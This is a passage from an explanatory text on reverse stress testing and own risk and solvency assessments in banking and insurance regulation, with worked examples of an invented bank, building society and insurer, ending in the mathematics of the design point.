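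This is a serious objection, because losing the market's confidence affects insurers and banks differently. Depositors can empty a bank within days. Some life policyholders can also cash in their savings, but holders of fire or motor policies have no deposit to withdraw. An insurer that can no longer sell policies has failed under the FSA's definition, even though it may still pay every claim in full.

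The FSA kept insurers in the rule, including those in run-off. Life insurers asked whether "unviability" meant insolvency or run-off. In its 2011 answers, the FSA gave its general definition and said that losing authorisation or receiving an adverse audit opinion might start a firm's decline toward failure even if it was not yet insolvent. The insurers also asked how the rule related to the existing test of whether they had enough capital for a 1-in-200 stress. The FSA saw no explicit link, because a business model could fail without any shortage of capital.

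For an insurer that still sells policies, this is a good answer. The actuaries had shown that such a firm could afford to close, while the FSA wanted it to find out what might force it to close. The answer is less useful to an insurer already in run-off, which has no new business to lose. That insurer could still fail if, for instance, a large reinsurer could not pay or the company that handled its claims collapsed. But it could not work out from the FSA's general definition where to set the point of failure, so the actuaries were right to ask for guidance.

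### The rule today

When the PRA and the FCA replaced the FSA in 2013, both kept SYSC 20. On 3 August 2015 the PRA moved the rule for banks, with its two duties unchanged, into chapter 15, *Reverse Stress Testing*, of its rules on internal capital adequacy assessment. After that, the PRA's version of SYSC 20 applied only to insurers. The PRA explains its expectations for banks in supervisory statement SS31/15. The chapter *Reverse stress testing* (2023) in that statement keeps the FSA's definition of business plan failure. The PRA's near-final revision (2025) of the statement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also has a chapter on reverse tests.

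The PRA has relaxed the rule for small domestic deposit takers, its category for smaller banks and building societies that operate mainly in the UK, so that they need to run a reverse test only every two years. According to the PRA's *The strong and simple framework*, this change took effect on 20 January 2026, almost a year before the rest of their simplified capital regime. The PRA (2026) also allows them to run a more qualitative test, because smaller firms often lack the means for a full calculation. If a test is poor, supervisors can ask for an improved one the next year.

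By August 2020, the FCA's version of the rule covered only investment firms (FCA, *Reverse stress testing*, 2020). It was last in force on 31 December 2021. The next day, a new prudential regime for investment firms began, under which a firm assesses its capital, liquid assets and wind-down plans in a single process.

The PRA has also considered reverse tests for climate risk, in a policy that covers both banks and insurers. It published its final expectations, *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025), on 3 December 2025 as supervisory statement SS4/25, which it has since renumbered SS5/25. SS4/25 is now the statement for small deposit takers. *Climate risk under the clock*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes a climate reverse test as one that finds the point at which climate risks alone would make a firm fail.

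The PRA received 59 responses to its draft, 13 of which commented on reverse testing. UK Finance (2025), which represents 300 financial firms, had concerns about a reverse test specific to climate and wanted firms to be free to include climate in their existing reverse tests, with work in proportion to the risk. It argued that this would better show how climate could combine with other risks to cause failure. It also suggested alternatives such as sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when the firm alters an assumption. The PRA's final policy lets firms use reverse stress testing, sensitivity analysis based on scenarios, or both.

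The example of the invented building society supports UK Finance's point about combined risks. The society survives a slump in commercial property with £5 million to spare, so a flood that cost it £6 million during the slump would make it fail. A test of climate risk alone would miss this, because a £6 million loss is far too small to break the society by itself. But a combined test would help only if the board thought of putting the flood and the slump together. A separate climate test at least makes directors spend time on a risk that they might otherwise eliminate early from a long list.

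## Spread to Basel and EU rules, recovery plans and solvent exit plans

In August 2008, four months before the FSA's proposal, an industry body called the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group recommended reverse stress tests to financial firms, as the Basel Committee noted in its 2009 principles. Over the next ten years, international and European bodies added the test to their texts on stress testing, usually in weaker terms than the British rule. It also became a tool for designing recovery plans, which set out how banks would restore themselves after severe losses.

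### The Basel principles of 2009 and 2018

The 2009 text has 21 principles, 15 for banks and six for supervisors. The ninth says that a bank's stress testing programme should determine which scenarios could challenge its viability. The Basel Committee had found that before the crisis, banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings. It also found that banks often failed to pass on knowledge to the staff who needed it. Some retail lenders were cutting back on American subprime mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. The committee therefore wanted senior managers and all the main risk departments to take part in a reverse test.

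It also suggested that a bank look first at new products and markets that had never been through a crisis, at assets that are hard to trade, and at business lines where the bank's models showed an exceptionally good return for the risk. A very good return on a small measured risk may mean that the models have missed most of the risk.

The principles are recommendations for large, complex banks and have no legal force of their own. Smaller banks can apply them in proportion to their size. Supervisors "should" require corrective action if a bank's stress testing has material deficiencies, but they "may" ask for a reverse test. National supervisors could therefore cite an international text in support of reverse tests, but they were not obliged to ask for them.

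The committee replaced these principles on 17 October 2018 with a shorter set, *Stress testing principles* (2018). It said in its press release that it had kept the new text at a high level so that it could apply to many kinds of bank and jurisdiction. In the current version, which the committee consolidated with its other guidelines on 1 January 2026, reverse tests "can be useful" in helping banks find their core vulnerabilities. This is weaker than the 2009 wording, under which banks should run them. There are reasons for a shorter text, since stress testing had become routine by 2018 and detailed instructions date quickly. But the weaker wording makes it easier for a bank that dislikes reverse testing to drop it.

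Both versions start from outcomes such as a breached ratio, illiquidity or insolvency, whereas the UK rule starts from a loss of market confidence.

### The European guidelines

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), the EBA's predecessor, published its stress testing guidelines (GL32) on 26 August 2010. The draft was close to the British rule. Haben's slides from that March, *CEBS draft revised Guidelines on stress testing* (2010), set out the proposed procedure. A bank would identify scenarios that could lead to business failure, consider how likely they were, and then choose either actions to reduce the danger or triggers for acting later. It could do this in words as well as numbers. After the consultation, CEBS made clear that small banks could use simpler methods and run their tests less often.

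In 2013 the EBA reviewed how national authorities had applied GL32, and its *Final report on guidelines on institutions’ stress testing* (2018) summarised the results. Only a few authorities enforced the part of GL32 on reverse tests, and those that did often required the tests only for recovery planning. Authorities in many countries also saw that banks still did not use stress testing enough in senior managers' decisions.

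In 2018, after two consultations, the EBA replaced GL32 with new guidelines, which applied from 2019. The EBA expects banks to run reverse tests as a regular part of their stress testing, in proportion to their size and complexity. A bank may start from the point at which its business model becomes unviable, which is close to the UK definition, or from the point at which it is "failing or likely to fail". The latter is the EU's legal test for putting a bank into resolution, in which the authorities take control of it and impose losses on its owners and creditors. A bank can meet this test if, for instance, it has lost most of its capital or cannot pay its debts.

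EBA guidelines are more binding than the Basel principles but less binding than rules. Banks and supervisors must make every effort to comply, and each national authority must tell the EBA whether it complies within two months of the translations being published. An authority may choose not to comply if it gives its reasons.

One respondent to the consultations complained that the draft was too prescriptive and reflected best practice more than what European banks were doing. Others expected to need internal reorganisations. The EBA estimated that the new guidelines would cost banks nothing, because they only clarified what banks should already have been doing. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the EBA's review. If few authorities had required reverse tests, many banks would have had to start running them, which would have taken staff time. The cost could be close to zero only if banks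 were already running the tests voluntarily or still didn't run them under the new guidelines.

The EBA still lists the *Guidelines on stress testing* (2018) as applicable. On 26 June 2026 it revised its separate guidelines on how supervisors should review banks and run supervisory stress tests. The revised guidelines apply from 1 January 2027, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA updates SREP guidelines* (2026).

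| Text | Status | What a bank has to do | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK rule, in force 2010 | Binding rule | Identify what could make its plan fail, judge the likelihood, and act if the risk is too high | Loss of market confidence stops its business |
| Basel principles, 2009 | International recommendation | Include reverse tests in its programme | For example, a breached ratio, illiquidity or insolvency |
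| CEBS draft, 2010 | Proposed EU guidelines | Go from failure scenarios and their likelihood to actions or triggers | Business failure |
| Basel principles, current version | International recommendation | Consider reverse tests as a useful tool | As in 2009 |
| EBA guidelines, 2018 | EU guidelines; authorities comply or explain | Run reverse tests in proportion to its size | An unviable business model, or "failing or likely to fail" |

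### Setting a recovery trigger short of failure

Since 2014, EU law has required banks to keep recovery plans. A plan contains measures such as selling shares or a subsidiary, scenarios for testing them on paper, and indicators that show when the board should consider using them. The EBA's *Guidelines on the minimum list of qualitative and quantitative recovery plan indicators* specify categories of indicator that every plan must cover, including capital, but each bank chooses its own thresholds.

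The reverse stress test helps the bank choose its recovery scenarios by identifying the point at which it would fail. The bank then writes scenarios that stop just short of that point. The EBA calls these scenarios "near-default", meaning that the bank would fail if it did nothing but could survive if its recovery measures worked.

Take the invented bank from the first section, with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets and a CET1 ratio of 12%. Suppose its board concludes from a reverse test that companies and bond investors would abandon it once the ratio fell to 6%. In a slump, the bank loses €0.5 billion a quarter after earnings, which is one percentage point of the ratio. Its main recovery measure is to sell €1 billion of new shares, which would add two points but take two quarters to arrange. If the board wants a margin of one point for error, it should set the recovery trigger at:

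6% + (1% × 2 quarters) + 1% = 9%

It adds an early warning at 10% to give itself another quarter to prepare. In a seven-quarter slump, the ratio would move as follows.

| Quarter | No action | With the recovery plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12% | 12% | |
| 1 | 11% | 11% | |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | Early warning: managers prepare a share sale |
| 3 | 9% | 9% | Recovery trigger: the board decides to sell shares |
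| 4 | 8% | 8% | The sale is under way |
| 5 | 7% | 9% | The bank receives €1 billion |
| 6 | 6% | 8% | Without the plan, the bank fails |
| 7 | 5% | 7% | The slump ends |

This is a near-default scenario, because the bank would survive only by using the plan. A slump of five quarters would be too mild to test the plan, since the bank would survive without it. A slump of eight quarters belongs in the reverse test, because it would bring the ratio down to 6% even with the new shares.

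A bank that runs reverse tests only for recovery planning, as some did at the time of the 2013 review, may therefore overlook its worst dangers. It needs a scenario it can recover from, so it has little reason to study one it can't. The board of the invented bank would learn how to get through seven bad quarters, but might never discuss whether the bank had lent too much to businesses to survive eight.

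The trigger also depends on how quickly the bank can raise money. If the share sale took four quarters instead of two, the money would arrive in quarter 7, one quarter after the bank had failed. The Basel Committee found that before the crisis, stress testing at most banks did not lead anyone to challenge assumptions about the cost and speed of raising new capital. The Committee now tells authorities to consider whether the management actions in a supervisory stress test are consistent with the bank's recovery plan. This could expose a bank that says in one document that it can sell a subsidiary in three months and in the other that the sale would take a year.

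Banks and researchers define the breaking point in different ways. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, consider two options. One is the regulatory minimum of 4.5% plus applicable buffers, which would be 7% for a bank with only the standard 2.5% buffer. The other is the 300 basis point fall that the ECB chose for its 2026 exercise. However, their formula for the second option multiplies the starting capital ratio by 0.97. For a bank at 12%, that gives 11.64%, a fall of only 36 basis points, so a bank using the formula as written would look for scenarios far milder than the ECB's.

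The invented bank also needs separate indicators for deposits and liquid assets, because a capital ratio gives no warning of a run. It would have to arrange its measures against a run in advance, since it would have days rather than quarters to use them.

### Solvent exit

Firms write recovery plans on the assumption that they should continue. The PRA now also requires smaller British banks and building societies to prepare for a solvent exit, in which a firm stops taking deposits and closes after repaying all depositors and other creditors in full, remaining solvent throughout. UK Finance's *Responds to PRA Consultation on Solvent Exit Planning* places solvent exit between recovery and resolution in the PRA's framework.

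The idea of solvent exit plans came from the PRA's wish to make it easier for new banks to enter the market. Its chief executive, Sam Woods, argued in a 2021 speech that easier entry needs a reliable and safe way out, according to Freshfields' *Failing to prepare or preparing to fail*. The PRA published its final policy, *PS5/24*, on 12 March 2024. It consists of a binding chapter in the rules on recovery plans, a statement of what the PRA expects, and an updated statement on new and growing banks. The policy took effect on 1 October 2025 and excludes systemically important banks.

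Under the PRA's *SS2/24* (2024), a firm prepares for a solvent exit as part of its ordinary business, even if it does not intend to close. It works out what steps it would take, what could obstruct them, what they would cost and which indicators would show that it should consider leaving. It writes a detailed execution plan only if an exit becomes a real prospect.

The invented building society from the previous section shows why the timing matters. It has £150 million of capital, £1,350 million of home loans and £300 million of commercial property loans. Suppose it could sell the home loans at a 2% discount, losing £27 million, and the commercial loans at a 10% discount, losing £30 million. Staff, computer systems and advisers would cost another £55 million until it had repaid the last saver. Closing would cost £112 million in total, so the society could afford it only if it started before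 losing more than £38 million.

The society would lose the ability to close safely before its lenders abandoned it, at losses of £50 million, and before it fell below its regulatory minimum, at £80 million. It lost £45 million in the commercial property slump that it survived in its reverse test, and by then it would be too late for a solvent exit, even if the cost of closing stayed the same. Although solvent exit comes after recovery in the PRA's framework, a board may have to choose between them early, because a failed attempt at recovery can use up the money needed to close.

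The PRA adopted a similar policy for insurers, PS20/24, in December 2024, and it took effect on 30 June 2026. Closing an insurer usually takes longer, because some policies run for decades. The insurer can pay claims as they fall due or transfer its policies to another insurer. PS20/24 builds on the run-off calculations that the Actuarial Profession had pointed to in 2009. However, a firm that has set aside enough money for run-off may still lack the staff, systems or buyer to carry it out.

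### What each exercise asks of a board

| Exercise | What the board imagines | What it has to find | When it should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse stress test | The firm has failed despite every available action | The events that could cause this | Now, if the risk is too high |
| Recovery plan | The firm is close to failure and wants to continue | Measures that would restore it in time | At the recovery trigger |
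| Solvent exit plan | The firm is solvent and will stop | A way to repay everyone in full | While it can still afford to close |

Directors can be too optimistic in each exercise, but in different ways. In a reverse stress test, they can dismiss a scenario that would break the firm as too unlikely. In a recovery plan, they can overestimate what buyers would pay for the firm's shares or assets. A solvent exit would end their own jobs, so they may set its indicators so low that the firm always tries to recover first.

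Any mistake in the reverse test also carries over into the recovery plan. Suppose investors would abandon the invented bank at 8%, not at 6% as its board believed. The bank would then fail in quarter 4 of the slump, one quarter before the money from its new shares arrived, even though its managers had followed the recovery plan exactly.

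## The own risk and solvency assessment in insurance

Insurers in the EU run reverse stress tests as part of their own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). An insurer already has an official figure for the capital it needs, the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), so the ORSA is most useful where the insurer's own estimate differs from the SCR.

### From the UK's capital assessments to Article 45

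In 2002, European insurance supervisors published a report prepared under Paul Sharma's chairmanship. According to Siri's *Corporate Governance of Insurance Firms After Solvency II* (2017), they linked insurers' failures and vulnerability to underlying weaknesses in management or operations. A capital rule does little about such weaknesses, because a badly run insurer can lose whatever capital it has.

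The UK had an early version of the ORSA. From the end of 2004, the FSA required insurers to make individual capital assessments, in which each firm estimated the capital it would need to survive all but the worst year in 200. The FSA reviewed the estimate and told the firm how much capital to hold, which could be more than the firm's own figure.

The European Union's *Directive 2009/138* (2009), which created Solvency II, applied from 1 January 2016. It also requires each insurer to assess its own solvency needs, but that assessment does not determine how much capital the insurer must hold. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) sets that amount, based on a one-in-200-year standard. Most insurers calculate the SCR with the standard formula, whose factors are averages that may not suit a particular firm.

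Article 45 of the directive, which EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment* reproduces, divides the ORSA into three parts:

- **Overall solvency needs.** The insurer assesses what it needs, given its particular risks, its business strategy and the limits its board has set on risk.
- **Continuous compliance.** It checks that it will keep meeting its capital requirements and the rules on technical provisions, which are the sums it sets aside for future claims.
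- **Deviation from the SCR's assumptions.** It assesses how far its risks depart from those that the formula, or its approved internal model, takes for granted.

An insurer measures the deviation by the SCR's standard, but it can measure its overall needs by a different one. If its board wants it to survive all but the worst year in 500, its overall needs rise and the deviation stays the same.

The assessment is "own" because the insurer chooses the methods, though it must be able to justify them to its supervisor. It also chooses how far ahead to look, as long as it covers both the short and the long term, whereas the SCR covers one year. It decides which risks matter, including those it cannot quantify, such as a court ruling that changes what its policies cover. EIOPA's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* (2018), a set of slides for a Dublin meeting, describes a sequence in which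 the insurer assesses its significant risks, decides on a planning period, calculates scenarios, defines management actions, draws up a capital plan and reports the results.

### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer sells home insurance along one river valley and pays pensions for life. It has own funds (Solvency II's term for an insurer's capital) of €150 million. Its SCR under the formula is €100 million, so its cover is 150%, and the board plans to pay a dividend of €10 million.

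The formula allows 28 for flood and 96 for everything else. The total is less than the sum of 124, because the worst flood and the worst year for everything else are unlikely to coincide. If the two are independent, the calculation is:

√(28² + 96²) = 100

The insurer's staff then mark every insured home on a map and discover that a large share of them stand on the same flood plain. They estimate that a 1-in-200 flood would cost 95. This gives:

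√(95² + 96²) ≈ 135

The concentrated flood risk therefore adds 35. The formula is too harsh on the pensions, however. It tests them against a permanent 20% fall in death rates, since pensioners who live longer cost more, and the insurer judges from its own records that a smaller fall is severe enough. The allowance for everything else drops from 96 to 81:

√(95² + 81²) ≈ 125

This removes 10. The insurer needs 125 on its own view, so its cover is 150/125, or 120%. The board has set a minimum of 130% for this measure, so it must act even though the insurer comfortably meets its legal requirement.

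The board should examine the deduction of 10 more sceptically than the 35, because an insurer's own records may span too few years to show how quickly death rates can change. Without that deduction, the insurer would need 135 and its cover would be only 111%.

The insurer could restore the cover by raising new capital or by paying a reinsurer 1 a year to bear any flood losses between 75 and 95. With the reinsurance, a 1-in-200 flood would cost the insurer 75 rather than 95, which would lower its capital need to √(75² + 81²), or about 110.

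| Choice | Own funds | Need, own view | Cover, own view | Cover, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the dividend | 140 | 125 | 112% | 140% |
| Cancel the dividend | 150 | 125 | 120% | 150% |
| Cancel it and raise 12.5 of capital | 162.5 | 125 | 130% | 163% |
| Cancel it and buy the reinsurance | 149 | 110 | 135% | 149% |

The reinsurance does not reduce the SCR, because it starts at losses of 75 and the formula assumes a flood loss of only 28. Buying the reinsurance therefore lowers solvency cover slightly under the formula but raises it by 15 points on the insurer's own view. A board that looked only at the formula would pay the dividend and not buy the reinsurance.

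The insurer also has to check that it will keep complying as its business grows. Suppose it buys the reinsurance, and its plan adds 10 a year to the SCR and 3 a year to own funds. After three years it would have own funds of 158 and an SCR of 130, for a cover of 122%. A loss of 40 today would leave it with 109, enough to meet its SCR of 100, but the same loss in three years would leave it with 118, which would breach its SCR of 130.

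### The same insurer in reverse

Most of the insurer's customers come through one bank, which sells them home insurance with their mortgages. The board judges that the insurer would fail if this bank stopped selling its policies, and that the bank would stop once own funds fell to the SCR of 100.

Buying the reinsurance reduces the amount the insurer can lose before reaching that point from 50 to 49, because the insurer has paid the premium and the reinsurer pays nothing until a flood costs 75. The contract brings the insurer back within its board's limit, but a slightly smaller flood can now bring the insurer to that point.

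Suppose the board finds a different contract that covers flood losses between 35 and 55, for 3 a year. The price is higher because smaller floods are more frequent. A 1-in-200 flood would still cost the insurer 75, so its need is still about 110, and its cover is 147/110, or 134%. But it would now take a flood of 67 to break the insurer. The insurer would pay the first 35 and the last 12, for a loss of 47, and the reinsurer would pay the 20 in between.

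The two contracts look almost the same in the capital calculation, which considers only how much the insurer would lose in a 1-in-200 flood. The reverse test shows the difference because it looks for the smallest flood that would be too much. With the second contract in place, and an SCR that stays at 100, the board could list these breaking scenarios:

| Breaking scenario | Loss to the insurer | Own funds left |
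|---|---|---|
| A flood of 67 | 47 | 100 |
| A flood of 50, and the reinsurer cannot pay | 50 | 97 |
| A flood of 40 and a fall in share prices | 35 + 12 | 100 |
| The bank starts selling its own home insurance | None at first | 147 |

More capital would help with the first three rows but not with the last, where the insurer loses its customers while it is still well funded. The insurer could prepare for that only by finding other ways to sell its policies. An insurer can describe a risk like the bank's plans in an ORSA without attaching a probability or a capital charge.

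### Two use tests

People use the term "use test" for two different duties in Solvency II. One, in Article 45(4), requires every insurer in the regime to make the ORSA an integral part of its business strategy and to take it into account on an ongoing basis in its strategic decisions. An insurer must also repeat the assessment without delay after a significant change in its risks, so the invented insurer could not wait for the next annual round if it bought a competitor in the same valley.

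Article 120 applies only to insurers that want to calculate their SCR with an internal model. They must show that the model is widely used in the firm and plays an important role in its governance. In particular, they must use it to manage risks, make decisions, and assess and allocate capital, including in the ORSA. They must also run the SCR calculation about as often as they use the model for those other purposes. A supervisor should refuse to approve a model that does not meet these requirements. If an approved model later stops meeting them, the insurer has to present a plan to fix this, and the supervisor can eventually require the insurer to use the standard formula instead.

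Article 120 is easier to enforce because a supervisor can withhold approval of a model. Every insurer has to produce an ORSA, but it needs no approval, so the supervisor can't use this penalty against a board that ignores it. The supervisor has to judge from the firm's records whether the assessment influenced anything. If the invented insurer's board bought its reinsurance in March and in June received an ORSA recommending the purchase, the ORSA would describe a decision the board had already made. Minutes showing that directors cancelled a dividend after seeing the flood map would be much better evidence of influence.

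The use test in Article 120 has a drawback. An internal model's result is the insurer's capital requirement, so the insurer has a reason to prefer assumptions that give a low number. The use test then obliges it to run its business on those same assumptions. An insurer on the standard formula doesn't have this incentive, because underestimating a risk in its ORSA doesn't lower its capital requirement.

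Both tests demand a lot of directors. Siri describes an exceptional extension of their duties, far beyond monitoring the chief executive and assessing the general direction of the business, and doubts that narrow rules necessarily improve risk governance. For example, a board can follow every procedural rule about the ORSA without asking why so many of its customers live on one flood plain.

### Candour and self-protection

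Under Article 45(7), the ORSA may not be used to calculate a capital requirement. If it were, drawing the flood map would have raised the invented insurer's required capital by 25, giving the insurer a financial reason not to draw it. For a similar reason, the FSA did not base capital charges directly on the results of reverse stress tests.

But insurers must report the results of every ORSA to their supervisor, and Article 45(7) still allows other ways of raising the capital requirement. Under Article 37, a supervisor can impose a capital add-on in exceptional circumstances, for instance when an insurer's risks depart significantly from the assumptions behind its SCR. Insurers report on any such departure in their ORSA. A supervisor who read the invented insurer's assessment could investigate and then impose an add-on of up to 25, which would reduce its legal cover from 150% to as low as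 120%.

The incentives are also lopsided, because the insurer may face an add-on if it reports that the formula understates its flood risk but gets no relief if it reports that the formula overstates its longevity risk. To lower its SCR, it would have to apply separately to use an internal model or to replace some of the formula's factors with its own.

A manager who worries about an add-on can make a risk look smaller without lying. She can describe the flood plain in words and leave out the estimate of 95, or spread the risk over a ten-year horizon. Such choices are hard to challenge because the insurer is free to choose its own methods. In 2018, EIOPA told insurers to treat the ORSA as part of the wider supervisory review and advised them, "Don't hide risks, but show how you manage". This is sensible advice for the invented insurer, since a supervisor has less reason to impose an add-on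 if the reinsurance is already in place, but it is less helpful when an insurer has no good way to manage a risk.

The ban on using the ORSA as a capital requirement therefore reduces the risk to insurers of being candid, but does not remove it. Outsiders do not see the full assessments, so it is hard to know how much insurers hold back. EIOPA found that many insurers relied too heavily on the standard formula, but this could as easily come from a lack of effort as from a fear of capital add-ons.

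### The American and international versions

In the United States, each state supervises its own insurers, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) writes model laws for the states to enact. NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), or Model Act 505, introduced the ORSA there. According to NAIC's *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, the ORSA is meant to promote good risk management and to give supervisors a view of the whole insurance group as well as its separate companies.

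The act applies to insurers that write more than $500 million of premium a year and to groups that write more than $1 billion. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 58‑10‑725. Exemption*, an insurer is exempt only if it is below both thresholds, so an insurer with $300 million of premium in a group with $1.2 billion is not exempt. The EU has no such threshold within Solvency II, though the smallest insurers are outside the regime.

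American insurers send a confidential summary report to their lead state at least once a year. The NAIC's guidance manual divides the report into a description of how the insurer manages risk, an assessment of its risks in normal and stressed conditions, and an assessment of the group's capital now and over the period of its business plan. Supervisors are not supposed to treat the group's own capital figure as a regulatory minimum.

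*Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)* gives the position of NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders. NAMIC would not oppose the act as long as states kept the thresholds and all the confidentiality protections, and let companies assess their own risk "in their own way".

Insurers and supervisors are still arguing about that freedom. NAIC's *Financial Condition (E) Committee* (2026) contains 25 responses to a survey on the manual. One respondent complained that supervisors were asking for detailed breakdowns that the company did not use to manage risk, and saw this as a move away from the "Own" in ORSA. Another reported that health insurers' reports ranged from a handful of pages to more than 500, regardless of company size, and that supervisors rarely let insurers remove information once they had included it. If that is right, an insurer that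 volunteers a new analysis may have to repeat it every year, which gives insurers another reason to volunteer less.

The supervisors adopted a revised manual on 23 July 2026, to take effect as the December 2026 edition. In it, they ask for a high-level summary of how each material category of risk contributes to the insurer's capital needs. Mike Yanacheak, an Iowa supervisor who co-chairs the group responsible, argued that an assessment of capital means much more when supervisors can see which risks are using it up. The American Council of Life Insurers still had concerns about the wording. The invented insurer supports Yanacheak's point, because supervisors could not tell from the figure of 125 alone that flood is the main reason it exceeds the formula. An insurer that cannot produce even a rough breakdown probably isn't using its capital figure to choose between risks. But insurers may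 still use their own capital measure, and requiring one standard breakdown would take away much of that freedom.

The international standard is Insurance Core Principle 16 (ICP 16) of the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which adopted its core principles in 2011. It has no legal force until national authorities put it into their own rules. Under ICP 16, supervisors should require insurers to assess regularly whether their risk management is adequate and whether they are solvent now and likely to remain so. The board and senior management are responsible for this assessment. The insurer must also examine whether it could stay in business over a longer period than the one its capital requirement covers. The guidance suggests reverse stress tests for finding the scenarios most likely to make an insurer fail. These tests can be largely qualitative, because they are meant to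 help managers decide what to do rather than to measure capital.

| | EU: Article 45 | US: Model Act 505 | International: ICP 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers covered | All those under Solvency II | Above $500 million of premium, or in a group above $1 billion | Set by each national authority |
| Frequency | Regularly; annually from 2027, with exceptions | At least annually | Regularly |
| Effect on required capital | None directly, but an add-on is possible | Own figure is not a regulatory minimum | A separate principle covers required capital |

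### New EU duties from 2027 and the UK's rules

*Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) adds to what an ORSA must contain. Member states must apply the changes from 30 January 2027. Insurers will have to carry out the assessment every year. Small and non-complex insurers, and some captives (insurers that mainly cover the risks of their own corporate group), may do so every two years unless their supervisor wants it more often.

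Every insurer will have to analyse the state of the economy and how the economy and financial markets might develop, including interest rates, inflation, pandemics and the insurer's own links to other financial firms. It will also have to assess whether it could pay its policyholders and other creditors on time under stress. An insurer could face the same danger as the invented bank did in a run if many customers cashed in their savings policies at once.

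A supervisor can also ask larger insurers, giving its reasons, to analyse how their own activities might affect markets and become a source of systemic risk. An ordinary ORSA considers how a market crash would affect the insurer. This analysis also considers whether the insurer would make the crash worse by selling its bonds, which depends on how many other insurers hold the same bonds. Since no insurer can tell this alone, supervisors are to combine the results across firms and tell insurers what to consider in future assessments. Haldane wanted something similar for banks in 2009.

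The new Article 45a requires each insurer to assess whether it has a material exposure to climate change risks and to justify its answer. If it does, it must analyse at least two long-term scenarios, one in which global warming stays below 2°C and one in which it goes significantly higher. It must repeat the analysis at least every three years. Small and non-complex insurers must assess their exposure but need not run the scenarios. In December 2025, The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) noted that the more detailed rules on managing sustainability risks were still unsettled.

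Long-term scenarios like these may reveal more about a business plan than about capital. The invented insurer renews its home policies every year, so it can raise premiums as floods become more frequent. If the average yearly flood claim on the plain rises from €400 to €1,200 per home by 2050, the insurer could stay solvent by charging more. But many customers might then go without insurance, and the bank might stop lending on their homes, none of which a one-year capital calculation would show.

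The required scenarios also limit the insurer's freedom to choose its own. This limit is reasonable where insurers would otherwise neglect a risk that develops slowly, and the directive lets them decide the details of each scenario. But a firm might run only the two prescribed scenarios, even if a different one, such as a government ban on higher premiums for homes on flood plains, would do it more harm.

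The 2025 directive does not bind the UK, which has left the EU and keeps its own version of the ORSA duty in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA's *Solvency II* (2015), a letter sent that June, reported that the regulator had already reviewed a significant number of trial ORSAs, including some firms' second or third attempts. The PRA's *SS19/16* (2016) set out what the regulator expects of the assessment, the report and the firm's written ORSA policy. The current version, revised with effect from 31 December 2024, applies to all UK Solvency II firms and to the Lloyd's insurance market. The PRA sets out its climate expectations for insurers separately, in SS5/25, and since June 2026 UK insurers have also had to prepare for a solvent exit.

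## Finding the most plausible breaking scenario: the basic mathematics

The board of the invented bank in the first section had to choose among the combinations of mortgage and business loan losses that satisfied 50*m* + 35*b* = 4. Under the UK rule, a board can choose by ranking scenarios in words. A bank with a probability model of its risks can instead calculate which breaking scenario is the most plausible, and for the simplest models a short formula gives the answer.

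### The problem

A scenario is a list of shocks, one for each risk factor, such as house prices or interest rates. Write *x* for the scenario, *L*(*x*) for the loss it causes and *k* for the smallest loss that breaks the firm. The reference distribution is the probability model of the shocks, and *f*(*x*) is its density. The problem is:

among all *x* with *L*(*x*) ≥ *k*, find the one with the highest *f*(*x*)

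The problem uses density because any exact combination of shocks has zero probability. If one scenario has twice the density of another, a shock is about twice as likely to land in a small box around the first as in a box of the same size around the second.

The solution is called the design point. Glasserman, Kang and Kang (2013) explain in *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood* that the term comes from structural reliability, the branch of engineering that studies how structures fail.

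Suppose a larger bank faces two risks over the coming year, a rise in business failures and a fall in house prices. It measures each shock in standard deviations, with 0 meaning an ordinary year. It loses €3 billion for each standard deviation rise in business failures and €2 billion for each standard deviation fall in house prices, and it fails if it loses €12 billion. The bank therefore fails in the scenario (4, 0), a terrible year for businesses with ordinary house prices, and also in (0, 6).

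### Distance from an ordinary year

The Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between a scenario and the average, allowing for how the factors usually move together. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) used it to measure plausibility in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. The greater the distance, the less plausible the scenario.

Suppose that business failures and falls in house prices have a correlation of 0.5. A year that is bad for both is then less surprising than one in which businesses fail while house prices boom. The scenario (2, 2) has a distance of 2.3, but (2, −2) has a distance of 4, although the individual shocks are the same size.

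With averages of zero, the formula is:

*d*(*x*) = √(*x*′*S*⁻¹*x*)

Here *S* is the covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each factor and the covariance of each pair. For two factors with variances of 1 and a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes:

*d*² = (*x*₁² − 2*r x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *r*²)

If the shocks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a scenario's density is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is its distance from an ordinary year. The breaking scenario with the highest density is therefore the one closest to an ordinary year.

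### The formula for a linear loss

A loss is linear if each shock costs a fixed amount per unit. If *a* is the list of these amounts, the total loss is *a*′*x*. For this bank, *a* = (3, 2) and the loss is 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂.

The design point must cause a loss of exactly *k*. Hurlin and colleagues explain that if a scenario caused a larger loss, one could shrink all its shocks slightly and still break the bank, and the smaller shocks would be more plausible.

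The task is now to minimise *d*² subject to *a*′*x* = *k*. Picture ellipses of equal distance growing outward from an ordinary year until one of them touches the line of breaking scenarios. By Lagrange's method for problems with a constraint, the point of contact satisfies *S*⁻¹*x* = *ca* for some number *c*, so *x* = *cSa*. Putting this into *a*′*x* = *k* gives *c* = *k* / (*a*′*Sa*). The design point and its distance are therefore:

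*x*\* = *k Sa* / (*a*′*Sa*)

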